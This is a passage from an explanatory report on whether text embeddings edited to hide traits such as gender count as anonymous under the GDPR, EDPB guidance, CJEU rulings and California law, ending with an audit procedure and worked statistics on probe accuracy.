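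The EDPB's comparison and the measure of conditional leakage probably treat guesses from the permitted label differently. If the file lists the subject of each complaint, the contractor can guess gender from the subject. Conditional leakage excludes that guess by design, but it arguably counts under the EDPB's comparison because it depends on the user's own entry in the file. Even a perfect version of TC-LEACE, the edit that leaves only what the label reveals, might therefore fail the No Inference criterion.

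To violate the criterion, a prediction has to be precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently, but the EDPB gives no minimum accuracy. An attack that reliably succeeds against one known person violates the criterion, however large the dataset. In one example that doesn't violate it, an attacker estimates the salaries of all of an organisation's employees but succeeds for only one, and can't tell which one.

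Attackers' average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to anonymity. It can be low even when they usually guess correctly for one group, as with Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, and a firm that reported only the average would miss that group.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, addresses the related question of when an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. Such a model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals from it or obtain such data by querying it. This standard protects people whose data helped to train the model. The support firm's users wrote their messages later, so a model that meets the standard can still turn their messages into vectors that are personal data.

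### Traits with extra protection

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. They include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. These extra restrictions don't cover gender or age. An identifiable user's gender is still personal data, though, and discrimination law may forbid a firm to act on it.

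The CJEU has held that data can belong to a special category because of what people can deduce from it. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which a public body published declarations of interests online, including the names of declarants' spouses or partners. Readers can usually infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that publishing such names counts as processing special-category data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the restrictions on such data apply whether or not the revealed information is correct.

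A contractor that predicts ethnicity from users' dialect and attaches the predictions to their accounts is handling special-category data, even if the probe makes errors. It is less clear whether the embeddings are special-category data before anyone trains a probe. Anyone can infer a protected trait from a partner's name, but inferring one from an embedding takes a classifier and labelled examples. If the possibility of inference were enough, almost any archive of personal writing would count as special-category data.

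These rules also make it harder to protect race than gender. To fit LEACE and test the result, the firm needs to know the trait for some of its users. The EDPB notes that anonymising data is itself a use of personal data, which requires a legal basis and, for special categories, one of the exceptions in Article 9. A firm may therefore be allowed to ask users for their gender but not their ethnicity.

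The United States has no single equivalent of the GDPR, but California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a firm draws them to build a profile of a consumer. It defines "deidentified" information as information that no one can reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer something about them. Read literally, this definition excludes an embedding that reveals a known user's gender. To qualify, the firm must also take reasonable measures to keep the information deidentified, publicly commit not to reidentify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. The EDPB, by contrast, treats the contract only as a supplement.

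### What firms and researchers claim

The table sorts common claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Names removed" | Deleting direct identifiers | Recognising people by codes, content or style, and predicting any trait |
| "Trait not linearly predictable" | Equal group averages, confirmed on new people | Nonlinear attackers, other traits and identification |
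| "Trait not predictable by the attackers tested" | Failure of several attackers trained on the released vectors | Better attackers or more labels, other traits and identification |
| "Bounded for every attacker" | A correct proof with a small enough ε | Whatever the bound allows, and what the attacker knows from elsewhere |
| "Anonymous" | No relevant party is reasonably likely to identify anyone | Traits of people whom nobody can identify |

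The SRB's description of its coded comments as anonymised belongs in the first row, although it concerned text rather than vectors. Cursor's description of its stored vectors as "one-way" doesn't fit any row, because it concerns how hard it is to reconstruct customers' code, not whether someone can recognise a customer or predict a trait.

LEACE's guarantee belongs in the second row, but as He and colleagues note, it holds only for the data used to fit the edit, so even this claim depends on a test for people outside that data.

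Liu and colleagues make a claim of the third kind about the last token's hidden state in their hospital system. They name one trait and one vector, report on two types of attacker, and say they aren't aiming for "universal sanitization". Their wording is a good example to follow, even though their scores with and without protection were too close to show a clear improvement.

The fourth kind of claim needs a correct proof and a small ε. Lyu, He and Li's very small ε came from a mistake in the proof, and the corrected guarantee from Maheshwari and colleagues still allows an attacker to be right almost every time. The stronger evidence for the corrected method was a test in which one kind of attacker failed, so in practice the claim belongs in the third row. Even a small ε wouldn't make the support firm's file anonymous, because the file includes the account number next to the noisy vector.

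The EDPB says firms shouldn't use words like "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable. The support firm could truthfully write that it keeps a numerical summary of each message under the user's account number. It could also state which kinds of classifier failed to predict gender from these summaries, and give the size and date of the test.

### How to audit the claim about a trait

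The procedure below tests whether specified attackers can predict a trait. A firm would also have to test whether someone could match its vectors to real people before calling them anonymous.

1. **Use the exact vector.** Test the file the recipient will get, including its labels and account numbers. The layer, averaging and rounding have to match, because two vectors from one message can leak very different amounts. The length limit matters as well. Liu and colleagues cut off prompts after 1,024 tokens, so an audit like theirs would miss cues that come later in a longer document.

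2. **Name the trait and the source of its labels.** A test for gender isn't evidence about religion. If the labels came from a survey, the result is about survey answers.

3. **Train several types of attacker.** Include logistic regression, a neural network and a support vector machine, all trained from scratch on the protected vectors. Give them as many labels as the best-informed recipient could have. Run them on the unprotected vectors too, because an attacker that fails there can't show that the protection works.

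4. **Test on unseen people.** Nobody in the test should have helped to fit the edit, choose between versions or train the attackers.

5. **Test within each task label.** Run the attack separately on billing complaints and delivery complaints. He and colleagues recommend looking at each group's score, because an average can hide a leak. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.65 for billing and 0.35 for delivery, and both groups count equally. The average is 0.5, but a contractor who knows the subject can reverse the ranking for delivery complaints and get 0.65 for both.

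6. **Combine several vectors per person.** If the recipient will hold fifty messages from each user, let the attacker use all fifty.

7. **Report a confidence interval.** Base it on the number of people, not vectors. Report accuracy on the most confident predictions separately, since those are the people most at risk.

8. **Retest after updates.** A new embedding model, a new edit or a better attack can make the old result worthless. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, because data that once was anonymous can become personal again as techniques improve.

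The confidence interval is easy to neglect when the result looks good. Suppose the firm tests a probe on 2,500 people, half of them women, with one vector each, and the probe is right about exactly 1,250. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500) = 0.01,

so the 95% interval runs from 48.04% to 51.96%. With two more correct guesses, the upper end would pass 52%. A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would score below 51.96% in nearly half of such tests. In practice, then, a test of this size can't rule out 52%.

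A probe with 52% accuracy is almost useless on a single message. But if the contractor has 101 messages from each user and the probe's errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 66% of the time.

The errors on one person's messages probably aren't independent, so the real gain from voting may be much smaller. The firm has to test the vote itself because it can't work out the gain from the single-message score.

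A larger test narrows the interval, but slowly. The firm would need about 9,600 people to get it down to one percentage point on either side. If the probe then scored exactly 50%, its true accuracy could still be 51%, the edge of the interval. Combining its guesses over 101 independent messages would raise that to about 58%.
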